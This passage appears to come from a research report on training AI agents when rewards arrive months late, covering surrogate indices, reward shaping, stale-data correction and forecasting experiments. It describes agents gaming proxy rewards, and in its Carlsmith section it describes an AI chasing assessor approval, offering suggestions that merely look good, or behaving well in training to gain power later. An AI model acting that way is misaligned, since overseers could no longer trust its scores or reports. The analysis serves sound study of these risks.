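The second set comes from an experiment whose late outcomes are not yet known. Researchers put each participant's early measures and background into the formula, and its prediction is the surrogate index. The estimated long-term effect is the average index in the treatment group minus the average in the control group. In the shop's case, developers could fit the formula to last year's shops, run new shops for a week, half of them with a discount, and compare the average predictions for the two halves.

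The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** assignment to the treatment is random, or as good as random once researchers adjust for background.
- **Surrogacy:** among people with the same early measures and background, knowing who received the treatment gives no further information about the late outcome. The early measures must therefore capture the treatment's whole effect.
- **Comparability:** early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

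Until the late outcomes arrive, nothing in the data can show whether these assumptions hold together.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which began in the late 1980s. A randomised trial had followed 4,405 participants and a control group of 1,040 for nine years, or 36 quarters. Over that period, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict this increase from the early results, using historical data on 13,725 people in three other counties.

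| Results used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| First 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the long-term effect for years. After six quarters, the index gave an estimate close to the nine-year effect, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of results.

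Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions, because they had the late outcomes. Surrogacy clearly failed with three or fewer quarters of results, because people in the programme went on to work more than people in the control group with the same early results. With six quarters, that difference almost disappeared. Comparability failed even then, since people in Riverside and the other counties had somewhat different long-term employment after the same early results. The index was still accurate, but developers could not count on that elsewhere. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data would have shown only that the effect lay between a fall of 18.6 points and a rise of 12.4.

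Researchers also needed nine years of data to learn that 18 months would have been enough. The experts in *Evaluating for the Long Term* agreed that a company cannot validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. A surrogate lets developers reuse what they learned from a few late outcomes, but someone still has to collect those outcomes.

### A discount that looks good for a week

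Suppose the shop normally sells 200 units a week at $20 each, and each unit costs it $12. Its profit is $1,600 a week, or roughly $20,000 over 90 days. If the agent cuts the price to $18 in the first week, the shop sells 300 units that week, but 60 of the extra 100 go to customers who would have paid full price later in the quarter.

| | Full price | $18 in week one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
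| Week-one sales | $4,000 | $5,400 | +$1,400 |
| Week-one profit | $1,600 | $1,800 | +$200 |
| Later profit from the 60 customers | $480 | $0 | −$480 |
| Effect on 90-day profit | | | −$280 |

An agent rewarded for first-week sales will learn to offer the discount. Rewarding first-week profit would not help, because the discount raises that too.

The agent would also learn the wrong lesson much faster than the right one. If profit varies from day to day as much as before, and sales vary in proportion, first-week sales have a standard deviation of about $3,490. Establishing that the discount raises first-week sales would then take about 195 shops, each running for a week, while establishing that it lowers 90-day profit would take about 10,000 shops, each running for the whole quarter.

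A surrogate index could make the same mistake. In past quarters, the shops with strong first weeks may mostly have had popular products that kept selling well. If each extra dollar of first-week sales came with $2 more profit by day 90, the index would put the discount's gain at $2,800. Popularity is a hidden common cause of early sales and late profit, and the discount doesn't increase it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such causes lead researchers to overestimate long-term effects. In the worst case, short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a way to estimate long-term effects despite hidden causes.

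Using more early measures can improve the prediction. Athey and colleagues describe a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. If its past advertisements were informative, clicks and purchases probably went together. A clickbait advertisement would attract clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the prediction would be much too high. Adding time spent on the company's website would reduce the error. The shop's developers could similarly add the average price and the number of orders from existing customers.

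Using a surrogate to evaluate a decision scores a change that someone has already chosen, whereas using it to train an agent starts a search for whatever scores highest. Sigerson and colleagues quote an expert who called the danger "metric gaming". A company might find that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and then send everyone a notification every 7 days. The early figure would rise, but it would no longer predict the late one. Reinforcement learning automates this kind of search, and each measure that developers add only changes where the agent has to search for a high score.

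### How often early results mislead

Early and late effects are usually in the same direction when people choose the changes to test. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which a launch decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft could find no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

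*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) supports the use of a surrogate index. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from estimates based on customers' actual revenue over 18 months. Policies that directly optimised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. A policy based on the index gave similar results to one based on the true long-term outcome, though Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power.

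The exceptions are more worrying for the shop. The experts said that reversals were most common in changes to content quality, in some pricing experiments, and in games that get more money out of players but drive them away. Facebook, for example, weakened the quality rules in its ranking system for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube did the opposite and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but higher than the comparison group's after three months.

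The 95% figure is therefore only weak reassurance about training. Netflix's staff were presumably not looking for changes that raised the two-week figure at the expense of the two-month one. An agent trained on the two-week figure would learn to choose such changes whenever they had the highest early scores, even if they made up only five in a hundred of its options.

### Updating the forecast as results arrive

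An early measure does less damage if developers keep correcting it with later results. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify does this when recommending podcasts. The reward is the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A system that waited for this reward would learn nothing about a new show's lasting appeal for two months.

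For each show, the algorithm estimates how many listeners will play it on each of the 60 days and how uncertain those estimates are. The starting estimates come from the complete records of older shows, as does the relationship between listening on one day and listening on another. As each day's records arrive, the algorithm updates the estimates for all 60 days, including days no listener has reached yet. To choose a recommendation, it draws a random set of plausible daily values for each show, adds them up and picks the show with the highest total, so shows with little data can still be recommended.

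Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the algorithm's regret, the reward it loses by not always recommending the best show. Apart from a small rounding error, the limit is:

e^(−V) × (the limit for an algorithm that waits for the full reward)

Here V is the information that the early results add about a show's true average reward. If they add none, V is zero and using them has no advantage over waiting for the late outcome. When V is one bit, the limit is half what it is when V is zero.

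In simulations with real listening records from 200 shows, the algorithm did almost as well as a hypothetical one that saw all 60 days immediately. An algorithm that rewarded only a return on the following day lost reward throughout. Most of the first algorithm's speed came from late outcomes that Spotify had already collected. When the researchers replaced the starting estimates fitted to those outcomes with uninformative ones, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited 60 days.

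In a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users, Zhang and colleagues compared the system with a model that waited for complete 60-day records and gave newer shows a default score. For recent shows, the system increased discoveries per recommendation seen by nearly 30% and active days over the next 60 days by more than 50%. Across all shows, active days rose by 7% while discoveries fell slightly, so an algorithm that maximised discoveries would have missed that improvement. The tested version always ranked shows by its best estimates, so the results provide little evidence about the value of the random draws.

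This is strong evidence that developers can learn about a 60-day outcome without waiting 60 days each time. However, the method assumes that new shows resemble old ones. Training changes an agent's behaviour to raise its score, so the records of past shops become a poorer guide as training goes on. The developers could correct the forecast when each quarter ended, but doing so for the first-week discount would again take about 10,000 shops.

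### Early rewards that cancel out

Like the redistributed rewards in *RUDDER*, one kind of early reward cannot change which behaviour is best, however wrong the forecast behind it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, in which developers add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. They assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every situation s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of:

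F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa. If there is no discounting, the potential at the end of the episode must be zero. Adding up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps shows why:

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

= −Φ(s₀), because Φ(s_T) = 0

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. Only the starting potential remains, and the agent's actions cannot affect it. The extra rewards therefore change the total by the same amount whatever the agent does.

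Suppose the shop's developers use the mistaken index as the potential, with no discounting of future rewards. The forecast starts at $20,000 and the price discount raises it to $22,800, so the agent receives an extra $2,800 in the first week. By day 90 the potential has fallen to zero, which cancels that gain. The extra rewards add up to −$20,000 with or without the price discount, so offering it is still $280 worse than charging full price.

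*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates what happens when an agent is rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalized for moving away. In its example, an agent on a bicycle loses a point for every move and gets 100 points for reaching its goal. If it also gets 3 points for every move in the right direction, it does better by riding in circles than by reaching the goal. Basing the extra reward on a potential solves the problem, because the agent then loses 3 points for every move in the wrong direction. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards its goal, with no penalty for riding away, rode in circles around its starting point.

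Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward has this guarantee for every task. Most business proxies have a different form. If the developers train on first-week sales and then end the episode, the agent keeps its $1,400 and loses no reward for the customers it took from later weeks. The same problem occurs with clicks, monthly sales bonuses and a grader's approval. To get the guarantee, the developers would have to continue each episode until day 90 and include the real profit in the reward.

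### Which goals the surrogate favours

Rewarding an early measure in place of the late outcome changes which goals training reinforces. Suppose a grader forecasts 90-day profit after a week, and the forecast is the agent's only reward. An agent that wants the grader's approval has reason to do whatever scores best, while one that wants 90-day profit will score as well only if the grader recognises which actions are profitable.

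Suppose the grader consistently overestimates the discount's effect by $500. The discount appears to gain $220 when it really loses $280. An agent that refuses to offer it in order to protect profit scores $220 less, so training makes the refusal less likely. Training on more shops would only reinforce the mistake. The agent might come to care about approval instead of profit, or it might still care about profit but come to believe that discounts increase it.

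Carlsmith discusses this kind of training as a way to give a model long-term goals. A company that wants an AI to maximise its profit over a year does not have time to train the AI on many year-long episodes. It could instead reward the AI's short-term behaviour according to whether it seems likely to lead to long-term profit. Carlsmith leaves open whether the AI would learn to pursue profit or good assessments from the company. He argues that if the assessor is accurate and hard to manipulate, an AI that pursues profit directly could score as well as one that pursues approval, or better, since it wastes no time thinking about the assessor.

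An agent that wants only approval could still be useful for long-term work, even if it has no long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines an AI that helps someone make a billion dollars by the end of the following year, legally and ethically, but cares only about the reward for its next suggestion. If the person can recognise good suggestions, even without being able to think of them, the AI's best strategy is to provide them. Otherwise, it will produce suggestions that merely look good.

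Carlsmith also worries that judgments of long-term results may be "noisier" than the results themselves, which makes it harder to control which long-term goal the AI acquires. In his example, an AI's behaviour seems likely to make a company successful in three years, but the assessor cannot tell whether it will also do a lot of harm to others. A reward based on what actually happened after three years could distinguish the two cases. An assessor who can't tell them apart may reinforce a goal the company never intended, including one that leads the AI to behave well in training in order to gain power later. The length of the episode would not limit how far ahead such a goal could reach, because the assessor can reward behaviour for its expected effects however far in the future they are.

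The argument is plausible, but Carlsmith offers no experiments to support it and compares a human assessor with an unusually informative late reward. The shop's profit on day 90 would not reveal harm to other people either. An assessor can at least ask about such harm, so a reward based on the assessor's judgment could sometimes specify a long-term goal more precisely than the late outcome would.

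## Is waiting months for each reward impossible or only slow?

Developers who train only on the real day-90 profit can finish about four rounds a year if each round waits for the last. In every round they run some shops, collect the profits, update the agent and open new shops with the updated version. If a question takes n shops to answer and they can run m shops at once, the wait is:

time = 90 days × (n/m, rounded up)

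By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting the effect of a $50 choice takes about 314,000 shops. With 1,000 shops in parallel, that means 314 rounds of 90 days, or about 77 years. Detecting a $2,000 effect, which in this example is the difference between getting all 40 decisions right and getting them all wrong, takes only about 200 shops and a single round. The developers could therefore tell a very good shop manager from a very bad one in 90 days, but finding out whether one particular discount was a good idea could take decades.

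Running 314,000 shops in parallel would remove nearly all of the wait, giving the developers an answer about the $50 choice after one quarter. But adding more shops can't shorten the wait to less than a quarter, and training usually takes a series of updates, each building on the last. The 150 updates in the *GraphHCA* experiments would have taken about nine hours. At one per quarter, they would take 37 years. Ten updates, the smallest number with which Millidge reports strong gains, would take about two and a half years.

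The agent could still improve in the meantime. By the earlier estimates, one round of 1,000 shops is enough to gain about $126 per shop per quarter, and ten rounds are enough to gain about $383.

### Starting a new group every day

The developers could open 11 shops every day, instead of all of them on the same day, and keep about 1,000 running at any time. From day 90 onwards, results would arrive daily and the developers could update the agent daily.

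This schedule gives them more updates but still only about 4,000 profit figures a year, so the $50 choice still takes about 77 years to evaluate. To evaluate it much sooner, they need more shops. If they opened 1,000 every day, 90,000 would be running at once, and the last of the 314,000 results would arrive after about 13 months.

Daily updates also make the data stale. Once the schedule is running, each profit figure comes from a shop that opened 90 days earlier, under a version of the agent that is now 90 updates old. Developers who wait for a whole round avoid this because the agent doesn't change while the shops are running. Overlapping groups make the most sense for a company whose customers open shops throughout the year anyway.

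### Correcting for an older version

Suppose the older version often ordered extra stock before offering a discount, and the newer version rarely does. The old profit figures then show how discounts work for a different kind of manager. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which counts each old episode according to how likely the new version would have been to act the same way:

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

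Π means that the training program multiplies the ratios for all the decisions in the episode. An episode that the new version would be twice as likely to produce counts double. The weights average 1, but the more they vary, the fewer episodes the data are really worth:

effective number of episodes ≈ n / (average of w²)

For example, the old version might toss a coin for each of the 40 decisions, while the new one picks one of the two options 66% of the time. The ratio of the new probability to the old is then 1.32 or 0.68 for each decision, and its square averages about 1.1. If the decisions are independent, the squared weight for the whole episode averages 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45, so the data from 1,000 shops are worth about as much as data from 22 fresh ones.

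The loss comes from a few shops that are weighted far too heavily. A typical shop has a weight of about 0.12, but roughly one in 1,000 happens to match the new version's preferences in at least 30 of the 40 decisions, which gives it a weight of 85 or more. If luck added $5,000 to that shop's profit for the quarter, the estimated average profit would rise by about $425.

A smaller change in the agent does much less damage. If the new version picked its favourites only 55% of the time, 1,000 old shops would be as useful as about 670 fresh ones. The number of updates therefore matters less than how far they have moved the agent's probabilities.

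Developers can also weight each decision by its own ratio and ignore the other 39. In the 66% example, this loses about a tenth of the data's value instead of 98%. It gives the right answer if each decision's effect on profit doesn't depend on the others, but not if a discount raises profit only when the agent has ordered extra stock. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of weighting, applied to each token, as the standard correction, but cautions that it does not make arbitrarily old data as good as fresh data.

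Most methods also clip the ratios, which limits how much any one ratio can affect an update. This reduces noise but makes the correction less exact. *RAPID* (2025), which multiplies the ratios across a whole response, found clipping crucial to keep the product from growing too large.

Experiments with language models suggest that data can still be useful when it is dozens of updates old. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on school-level mathematics, and split each batch of 256 attempts into 32 successive updates. With clipped ratios, final accuracy was 52–54%, about the same as with fresh data (52.6%). Ignoring the staleness lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 points, and unclipped ratios did no better.

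In a longer experiment, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 1,600 updates, with less encouraging results. Average accuracy fell with all three algorithms as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) raised that number to 1,024. The usual clipping limits then blocked too much of the learning, and widening them restored strong early progress. Training instability came from updates that lowered the probability of responses the current model had already become less likely to produce.

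A lag of 90 updates is well within that range, so daily updates seem technically workable. But a correct answer in mathematics is still correct 90 days later, while an agent's customers may change in that time, and importance weights adjust only for changes in the agent.

Stale data can also be left out of the update. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, the developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, generated long responses in segments and could exclude the older ones. Doing the same with the shop would discard the agent's early decisions, such as the supplier contract on day 2, which have the longest-lasting effects.

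### What a delay costs in theory

Researchers have studied delayed feedback for more than two decades, usually by its effect on regret. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that when outcomes are random but the odds never change, a delay adds to regret without multiplying it:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σᵢ Δᵢ Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best option, and Gᵢ is, on average, the largest number of results for option i outstanding at any one time.

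The proof takes a learning algorithm designed for immediate results and adds a queue of results for each option. When the algorithm picks an option, it takes the next result from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the agent keeps choosing that option in the real world until a result arrives. Every result for an option comes from the same distribution, so its date doesn't matter, and the algorithm learns as it would without a delay.

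If a discount is $50 worse than full price and 1,000 results are outstanding, the delay adds at most $50,000 to the regret, however long training continues. Choosing the price by coin toss in 314,000 shops would lose about $7.85 million, because half the shops would get the worse option. By this measure, noise costs more than 150 times as much as the delay.

Regret measures lost profit, not time, so the theorem doesn't shorten the 77 years, but it does help explain them. Even if profit figures arrived on the first day, the developers would need almost exactly as long if they could still test only 1,000 shops per quarter.

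Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to tasks with many steps. For a broad class of algorithms that explore deliberately, the extra regret grows in proportion to:

H × S × A × (average delay, in episodes)

H is the number of steps, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. The proven limits are similar for updating as soon as each result arrives and for waiting until enough results have accumulated, so there is no strong theoretical reason to prefer daily updates.

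An additive penalty can still be very large. If the shop agent could face 100 different situations at each of its 40 two-way decisions, H × S × A would be 8,000. Multiplying by an average delay of 1,000 episodes gives 8 million, and the full formula multiplies this by another factor, which depends on the algorithm. This is a worst-case limit, and a model that already understood retail would probably do far better.

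The guarantees are weaker if outcomes can change in any way. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running several copies of the learning algorithm, creating a new one whenever all the others are waiting for results. With one decision per day and a 90-day wait, there would be 91 copies, each learning from about one decision in 91. If regret normally grows with the square root of the number of decisions, using 91 copies multiplies regret by √91, or about 9.5.

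Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, found a similar pattern for tasks with many steps. When the agent learns the loss from every action, including those it didn't take, the upper limit on regret grows roughly as √(K + D), where K is the number of episodes and D is the sum of all the delays. If every result arrives 90 episodes late, the multiplier is again √91. When the agent sees only the losses from its own actions, and those losses can change arbitrarily, the upper limit they proved grows faster, as (K + D)^(2/3). The only case in which Joulani and colleagues could confirm that delay must multiply regret is the one where the agent sees what every option would have earned.

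### Where real deployments differ

A real market falls between these two cases. Customers' habits change, but not in order to defeat the agent. Suppose the true effect of the discount drifts at random by about $20 from one quarter to the next. A round of 1,000 shops measures it with a standard error of $316. The developers can reduce the noise by averaging over many quarters, but the effect has changed since the older quarters. Even with the best weighting of old and new results, their estimate of the current effect would typically be wrong by about $80, however many decades of data they had.

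Waiting longer therefore cannot make up for having too few shops when the market is changing. The 77-year figure assumes that a discount's effect stays the same throughout. With 100,000 shops per quarter, the typical error would fall to about $29, because the developers could rely on recent results.

Adding more shops does not average out luck that all the shops share. If the whole market moves each shop's quarterly profit up or down by about $1,000, a comparison between this quarter's agent and last quarter's has a standard error of at least $1,400, even with a million shops. The developers can remove this error by running both agents in the same quarter.

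The effects of shops on one another are harder to remove. If 1,000 shops sell similar products, a discount in one may only take customers from the others. The comparison would show a gain, so every shop would learn to offer the discount, and the gain would disappear.

The theorems for stable environments also assume that the length of a delay doesn't depend on the outcome. But failing shops, for example, may close on day 30, while successful ones report on day 90. An agent that updated as results arrived would at first see mostly failures, and might start avoiding strategies that were working.

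Developers may replace a model before its outcomes arrive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later. If a shop had opened under Opus 4.5 on its release date, the successor would have been available before the shop reported its profit. The podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) gives Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, while METR's very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours.

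With a doubling time of about 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows by about 75% during a 90-day episode. A company that spent two and a half years on ten updates to one model would finish with a model that could complete tasks only about 1/300 as long as the newest model could. It would probably do better to switch to a newer model and start again.

The records of what happened in each shop would still be available after the switch, but importance weighting would be of little use. If the new model chose one option 85% of the time wherever the old one chose evenly between two, the average squared weight over 40 decisions would be about 8.5 million. The developers could still use the records to train a forecaster, or include them in the new model's training text. The late outcomes would then add to the new model's information about shops, without directly reinforcing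 any of its own choices.

### The older view that cost rises with the horizon

The best-known estimate of what long-horizon training would cost comes from a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that she wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing needed to train such a model as:

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

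F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, the time it takes to do roughly as much thinking as a person does in a second. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time it takes to tell whether one version of the model is better than another. K × P^α is the number of these comparisons that training needs, which grows with P, the number of parameters. Doubling the horizon doubles the computation needed for training, because each comparison takes twice as much.

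Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate for training was about 10³¹ arithmetic operations with horizons of around half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ with around nine hours, and 10³⁸ with around a year. Training GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, took about 10²³.

Her formula accounts for computation but not for time spent waiting for rewards. She noted that a long-horizon model would have to run much faster than a person, perhaps living through several subjective years in a few hours, because training would otherwise take too long. This works in a simulation or when a model writes a novel. It doesn't work for a real shop, where 90 days of sales take 90 days however fast the model runs.

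Cotra also argued that the effective horizon might be much shorter than the task, partly because a model might need only a few long examples. If 99% of the data involve one-step skills and 1% involve a simple lesson that takes 10,000 steps to test, the average horizon is about 100 steps. The average depends heavily on how well short skills transfer to longer tasks. In one version of her model, a fixed share of the remaining data goes to each successively longer timescale, from one second to about 32 years. If that share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes, and if it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years.

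Another of her reasons, which applies directly to the shop, is that an agent may need to act only at the start of an episode, with the consequences following without it. If the agent only chose each shop's supplier and people did the rest, developers would pay for a few minutes of computing instead of 90 days. The agent could advise 1,000 new shops a day, if that many existed, and the last result for a $50 choice would arrive after 13 months.

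The report's headline forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the error to algorithms, which improved by about 200% per year instead of the 30% Cotra had expected. The horizon assumption apparently mattered little, because her extreme estimates roughly cancelled out. Keeping only horizons of hours to days would barely have changed the forecast. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough to automate AI research.

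Rapid progress on software tasks is only weak evidence against the older view that training costs more when the outcome takes months. Time horizons on these tasks grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, but METR (2026) warns that these figures measure how much human labour a model can replace, not how long it can work by itself. Models can finish such tasks quickly and get an immediate check, so the effective horizon in training could still be short.

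### When waiting is worthwhile

The cost of an episode depends on what it earns as well as what it uses. A real shop makes money while it produces data, and an agent whose choices are no better than random gives up nothing by experimenting. The advertisers Lewis and Rao studied could run trials on a million people because reaching each person cost cents. But a failed shop might cost its owner far more than the agent's lessons from it are worth.

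The table applies the sample-size formula to 90-day episodes. Each time listed is how long it takes to get one reliable answer, so a series of updates that depend on one another would take several times as long. The cost per episode is net of what the shop earns.

| Effect | Noise | Parallel copies | Effect stays stable for | Net cost per episode | Time and total cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
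| $2,000 | $5,000 | 200 | 6 months | $1,000 | 90 days, $200,000 | Feasible |
| $50 | $5,000 | 314,000 | 6 months | $10 | 90 days, $3.1 million | Feasible for a very large platform |
| $500 | $5,000 | 1,000 | 2 years | $1,000 | 1 year, $3.1 million | Slow |
| $50 | $1,580, with a very good baseline | 10,000 | 2 years | $100 | 1 year, $3.1 million | Slow |
| $500 | $5,000 | 1,000 | 3 months | $1,000 | Effect changes before the year is up | Hopeless |
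| $2,000 | $5,000 | 200 | 6 months | $1 million | 90 days, $200 million | Hopeless on cost, unless the lesson applies to a vast number of shops |
| $50 | $5,000 | 1,000 | Any realistic period | Any | 77 years | Hopeless |

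## What happened when systems were trained on outcomes that arrive late?

Developers have trained several kinds of system on late outcomes. Some waited hours or days for each reward, and the rest used past events whose outcomes they already knew. Records of past events are very useful for training a model to predict, but much less useful for training it to act.

Suppose the shop's developers have last year's records for 1,000 shops. They could train a model to forecast each shop's 90-day profit from its first 7 days of records. They could immediately score any forecast against the actual profit, because the forecast would not have changed that profit.

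Suppose an agent is being trained to decide on day 8 whether to offer a discount. If the shop in the record offered one, the record shows its profit with the discount but not without it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the same point about a system that routes messages. Sending a message to one unit shows whether that unit was the right choice, but if it was wrong, the result doesn't show which unit would have been right.

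To learn about the missing alternative, the developers need an experiment, a simulator or a strong assumption. They might assume, for example, that the shops that offered discounts were otherwise just like the shops that didn't.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events. For each question, they picked a random date before betting closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability that the event would happen. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Always answering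 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

These events had already happened, so training didn't have to wait for their outcomes. Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question once, in date order, which took about three days on eight processors. When they repeated the questions, the model badly overfitted, in effect memorising what had happened. Developers therefore can't reuse old events indefinitely.

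The best algorithm was ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline from the reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. It improved the Brier score on 1,265 later questions from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding 100,000 automatically generated questions and averaging seven forecasts improved it to 0.190. That was better than OpenAI's o1, at 0.202, but much worse than Polymarket prices, at 0.151. The improvement from 0.199 to 0.190 is small for 11 times as many questions, and some of it probably came from the averaging.

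Later studies used larger models and varied the set-up:

- Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used questions that took days to several weeks to resolve. A separate language model read later news to determine what had happened.
- Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes training by the forecasting company Mantic, which researched each question in advance and gave the model a summary.
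- Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had the model search a dated news archive for itself, at several dates before each event resolved.

| Study | Model | Training events | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 110,000 | Brier 0.215 | Brier 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Brier 0.247 | Brier 0.179 |
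| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 | 38.6 out of 100 | 45.8 out of 100 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 | Brier 0.731 (several options) | Brier 0.626 (several options) |

The scores come from different tests, so only the change within each row is very informative. All four models were trained with policy-gradient methods and improved on questions they had not seen.

The model in *Future-as-Label* improved substantially from very little information. It was trained on the outcomes of 5,120 events, which contained at most 5,120 bits, and its Brier score on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved by 27%. It also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. These results fit Millidge's argument that a pretrained model may need only a small change.

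Forecasting also avoids some of the noise that makes the shop difficult. If a model makes four forecasts of the same event, all four have the same outcome, so differences in their scores come from the forecasts, whereas four shops each have different customers. Luck still matters, because the worst forecasts score best when an unlikely event happens, but it doesn't add a separate error to each attempt.

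The main danger is that the model already knows the answer, or finds it in an article with the wrong date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) describes the especially cautious step of withholding all articles from the last month before a question resolved. The other usual precaution is to choose events that happened after the model's pretraining data ended. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also warns that rewarding forecasts by known outcomes may encourage explanations that fit what happened, even if the evidence available at the time did not support them.

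#### Why GRPO makes forecasters overconfident

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation harms forecasting. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 100%.

| | Brier score of the 90% forecast | Brier score of the 100% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (90% of the time) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Event does not happen (10%) | 0.81 | 1 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.10 |

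The honest forecast scores better on average, because the certain one occasionally scores much worse. But in a group of two, GRPO gives the better forecast +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the size of the difference. The certain forecast scores better 90% of the time, so its average credit is +0.8, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with standard GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. That figure was 7.9% when they stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, though some answers then became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Ye and colleagues proved more generally that, for questions with several possible answers, subtracting the group's average reward preserves the expected direction of the update, while dividing by the standard deviation can shift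 the probabilities that training favours, though not always towards overconfidence.

#### Credit between forecasts

The agent in *AlphaBet* faces a small version of the shop's credit-assignment problem. In one variant, it keeps a notebook between forecast dates, so a note from the first week could improve its forecast in the fourth. Ye and colleagues reward each forecast separately, so the note earns no credit for improving the later forecast. They leave assigning credit across dates to future work.

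An advantage of this simplification is that each of the 3,965 forecasting tasks produced from the 1,028 events had a reward that applied directly to one forecast. The answers originally took weeks to arrive, but the model had to learn only from what it did on a single date.

Letting the model gather its own evidence adds actions to the task. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with GRPO on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search the web during training. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The difference in scores is too small to rank the two models.

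Old data works for these searches because developers can run a different search on the same archive and see what it finds. The search changes what the model knows but doesn't affect the event.

### Waiting one day for the answer

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained forecasters on events that had not yet happened. At 8 p.m. each day, the system collected 500 questions expected to resolve the next day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas would fall in a certain range. The model searched the web and made four forecasts for each question. The system stored the forecasts, looked up the answers at 8:30 p.m. the following day, added the rewards to the stored attempts and updated the model with GRPO.

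Three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained this way for eight days. Their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over that time. They also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions.

This is direct evidence that training can work when the reward arrives a day late. But the wait was very short, and the system still couldn't find answers to an average of 35.65% of questions on time, so Han and colleagues discarded those questions. At that discard rate, eight days would have produced about 2,600 usable questions and 10,300 rewards.

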